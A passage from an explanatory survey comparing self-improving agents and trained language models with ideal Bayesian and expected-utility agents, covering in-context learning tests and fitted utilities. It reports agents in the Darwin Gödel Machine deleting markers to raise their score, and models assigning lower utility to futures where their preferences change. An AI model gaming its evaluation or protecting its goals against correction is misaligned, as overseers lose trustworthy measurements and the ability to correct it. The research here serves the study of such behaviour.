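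Requiring proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the same score, deleting the markers would raise its utility, and the machine might well be able to prove that. The ideal of expected utility correctly predicts that a capable system will take such a shortcut when the measure allows it, just as it predicts this for AIXI and its reward signal. Someone who knew the scoring rule could have expected some kind of cheating but would have had to read the new code to learn how it was done. Zhang and colleagues could do that because the archive stores every change.

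Throughout, the researchers could rely on the code that the agents were not allowed to change. All agents ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, and a fixed program chose the parents and maintained the archive. These limits work only if the agents cannot get out of their isolated environments.

Later designs try to choose better parents or let the system change more of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their whole line of descendants and is meant to come closer to Schmidhuber's ideal. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a test before it starts doesn't cover the version that finishes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes, and that its performance improved in several fields.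 Observers can no longer assume that such a system will produce its next version the same way it produced the last.

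## Measurements of trained models against the ideal

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine all relied on a trained language model. Nobody wrote rules of inference or a utility function into that model, or into the similar models that the leading AI systems of 2026 are built around. The ideal might still describe these models if training pushes them towards it. Researchers have looked for this in a network's beliefs, by comparing its predictions with a Bayesian's, and in its choices, by checking whether they fit a utility function.

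### Why training on prediction favours Bayesian answers

Suppose a network learns from sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20%. The network isn't told that there are two coins. Of the training sequences that begin with a head, 68% have another head next. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to whatever comes next, so its best prediction after one head is a 68% chance of another. A Bayesian who knew about both coins would calculate the same number, because after one head the probability that the sequence came from the first coin is 0.8, and $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

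The same thing happens with any mix of processes. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from process $\nu$, so that the Bayesian predictor for this mix is $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\nu$. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the average loss of a network $\rho$ on sequences of length $n$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_n(\rho)=H(\xi_{1:n})+D^n_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

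The first term is the randomness in the data, which no predictor can remove. The second is the KL divergence, the network's extra loss, in bits, from differing from $\xi$. It is zero only if the network's predictions match the Bayesian predictor's, so the Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible loss. The Bayesian predictor's prior is the mix of training data.

The argument assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent $\xi$, and a training procedure that finds the right settings. Real training can produce a different model from the one the argument describes. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares Pythia, a family of open language models, with the exact minimiser of their training loss. The training text was cut into blocks, and during training the models made predictions only from passages that began at the start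 of a block. The exact minimiser would therefore use only those passages, and someone who knew only the loss would expect the models' fit to depend on where a passage stood in its block. But the models fitted the data about equally well wherever the passage stood, although nobody had explicitly trained them to ignore its position.

### Networks trained on random programs

If the prior is the mix of training data, a designer can choose the prior by choosing the data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to give networks a prior like Solomonoff's. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the output. Since Solomonoff's prior describes the output of random programs, the best predictor for these data is Solomonoff induction with limits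 on running time and memory.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore sampled some kinds of program more often, which made interesting ones 137 times as frequent. They prove that this preserves universality as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing and certain mild conditions hold. The new distribution is Solomonoff's prior for a different universal machine.

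Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for these data, so they also trained networks on a simpler source, in which a hidden tree determines how many recent bits matter. For this source, context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, gives the exact Bayesian answer. On 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer, a network of the type behind most current language models, matched it. The largest LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, came close.

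Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks only on 256-bit sequences. When they tested them on 1,024 bits, the transformers did badly and the LSTMs did best. Within the training length, an observer could have predicted the transformer's probabilities by running context-tree weighting. For longer sequences, this ideal no longer predicted what the transformer would do, even though the source followed the same rules and the transformer's training loss had been as low as possible.

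On the random programs, every kind of network had a lower loss than an upper bound that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs. They call the bound loose, so this doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. Larger networks did better, and all did worse on the output of longer programs. Transformers trained only on the random programs' output also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

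They do suggest that large language models' ability to pick up new tasks could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low loss is no evidence for this, because a network can achieve one by exploiting statistical regularities. The binary digits of π illustrate the difference. They look like coin tosses to a program that only counts patterns, but a short program can generate them, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn them. A test on ordinary text could hardly distinguish the two kinds of predictor, because statistical regularities are enough to predict much of it.

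Which Bayesian computations a network can perform also depends on its architecture. Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, showed this with small tasks that have a known posterior and that no network could solve by memorising. The tasks require different operations, such as adding up evidence, carrying beliefs forward while the world changes, and looking up a stored hypothesis by its content. A claim that a network is approximately Bayesian should therefore specify the task.

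### A small average error

Li and Teng calculate how badly a network with almost perfect average loss can do in a particular environment. Suppose one training sequence in a million starts with a certain opening, after which a fixed rule determines every bit. A network could ignore the rule and give each of the next 10,000 bits a probability of one half. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, because so few sequences have that opening.

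Measured as in Solomonoff's bound, the network's total squared error in that environment is about 5,000. For the exact Bayesian, the limit is 13.8. Averaged over the whole training mix, however, the network's extra error is at most 0.007. Li and Teng prove that the average is always this well behaved and that the worst case can always be this bad. In general, a network with an excess loss of $\eta$ can have an extra error of about $\eta/w_\mu$ in an environment with a training share of $w_\mu$. (They developed and drafted the proofs with AI tools, and say that they checked them.)

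This restricts what anyone can infer from a benchmark average. The average supports a forecast of the network's average score on tasks drawn from the same mix, but it barely constrains what anyone can predict about its behaviour in rare environments. A designer can improve predictions for rare tasks by adding more of them to the training data, but only if she knows beforehand which ones matter. If a family of tasks grows from one sequence in a million to one in a hundred, and the network gets equally close to the new mix, Li and Teng's limit on its extra error in that family falls from about 7,600 to 9.

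### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Many researchers had proposed that this learning is approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They checked a condition that any Bayesian reasoner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. If the reasoner generates more data from its own predictions, that data must not change its beliefs on average.

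Laplace's rule satisfies the condition, which is called the martingale property. After two ones and a zero, the rule gives a probability of 0.6 that the next bit is a one. If we let the rule generate that bit, a one raises the following prediction to 4/6 and a zero lowers it to 3/6. The average is $0.6\times\frac46+0.4\times\frac36=0.6$, the same as before. A system that violates the condition cannot be Bayesian about this kind of data, though satisfying it does not make a system Bayesian in every respect.

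Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2 and GPT-3 up to GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In one experiment, the prompt contained 50 tosses of a biased coin, and the model continued the sequence for 25 or 100 more. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in further tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on plain-English records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

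Some failure over long runs was inevitable. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the short runs. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which they say would matter if a drug company halfway through a trial asked a model to fill in the missing patients' data. The model's forecast for the last patient could depend on whether the company asked about that patient directly or had the model generate data for the others first.

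Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples can change a prediction. They argue that it is better to ask how much worse this makes the predictions. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 examples and measured how many bits the models lost per prediction compared with an exact Bayesian.

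| Task | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next toss of a biased coin | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Next of four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

The figures are for the models' probabilities after mixing in 1% of pure guessing, so that nothing has a probability of zero. The models were also closer to the Bayesian than to a rule that copies the observed frequencies, especially after few examples. They did less well at continuing pairs of numbers that followed a noisy line, where the smaller model lost 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

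A model whose average loss is within 0.02 bits of the Bayesian ideal can still make different decisions when its examples are reordered. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.70, and the model gives 0.63 when the examples come in one order and 0.77 when they come in another. Its average loss is then only 0.017 bits above the ideal, but a program that requests a medical test whenever the probability exceeds 0.75 would test the patient only with the second order. Chlon and colleagues' result therefore supports a prediction of the model's total score on such tasks, but not of a decision that lies near a threshold.

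Both groups used artificial data. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five of the model's own independent answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the evidence to mean that models are only approximately Bayesian when they generate at length, and it filters out generated data that break the rules. Both papers treat coherence as a property that designers may have to add.

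### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Bales expected competition and training to push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) have made the largest attempt to measure such coherence in language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

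To these answers they fitted a utility for each outcome, consisting of an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z),\qquad\text{with}\quad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ 69% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fit.

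The fit improved with the models' general ability, as measured by a standard test of knowledge. Preference cycles, like the one that kept Omohundro's agent driving around San Francisco Bay, became rarer. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. The value these models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires.

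These were early 2025 models, but newer ones behave similarly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on four topics. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and 88.9% in the worst case.

Mazeika and colleagues also found some support for Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals. More capable models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. Omohundro also derived a drive to acquire power from coherence, but the larger models, which were more coherent, valued non-coercive power no more than smaller ones did and valued coercive power less.

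### What the fitted utilities leave out

Answers to forced choices can depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging over both orders gives each outcome half the wins, so the two get equal utilities, as if the model were indifferent. Someone relying on those utilities would expect random choices, even though every choice could be predicted from the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by noting that people's judgments also vary with framing. They found larger models more consistent when the same comparison appeared in different forms.

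*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) proposes a broader check for moral choices. It offers a model actions based on six moral principles, first one at a time, then in all 15 pairs, all 20 triples, and all six together. If a model had a single fixed ranking, the principle it chose from all six would also be its choice in every pair that included it. The test varies the wording and order of the options at random so that no one phrasing dominates the results, but to predict the answer to a particular question, an observer has to know how its phrasing affects the answer.

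Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure also hides some variation, because it counts only which outcome a model picks more often. If a model picks the higher-ranked outcome in every pair just 60% of the time, the ranking scores 100% but wrongly predicts four in ten individual answers.

The remaining variation may be structured. In the board meeting described earlier, Alice, Bob and Carol each had a consistent ranking, but their votes formed a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that something similar may happen inside a language model. The model's choices form cycles that no single ranking can explain, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicts new choices better than one ranking does. This is compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking, which can be right about most pairs and systematically wrong about the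 rest. An observer who knew every ranking in the mixture would still have to find out which one the model was using at the time.

People most want to predict how a model will act when nobody is asking it to choose between "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is useful for forecasting an action, but the forecast would still be wrong in more than a third of cases. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also describes a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour.

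Asking a model about its principles may not close this gap. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it may deny such a preference when asked directly. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure how far a model's stated principle differs from the one that governs its choices in detailed scenarios. One of the three models it covers, Claude, mostly stayed neutral when asked for a principle, so there was usually no stated principle to compare with its choices.

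Fitted utilities also can't show that a model will always behave a certain way. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives every choice some chance of occurring. If the better of two outcomes is ahead by three standard deviations, the model should still pick the worse one about 1,350 times in a million. Showing that a model never crosses a safety limit would require separate evidence.

Some designers use a language model's judgments as the utility function of another program. The program prompts the model to estimate how much a customer would pay for various items, fits a utility function to the estimates, and chooses whatever scores highest. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent. For example, if a customer would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, she should pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug.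 No single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. These were estimates of a person's preferences, so they don't bear directly on Mazeika and colleagues' claim about the models' own. But a program that maximises expected utility perfectly could still recommend the mug or the pen depending on which question its designer had used to prompt the model.
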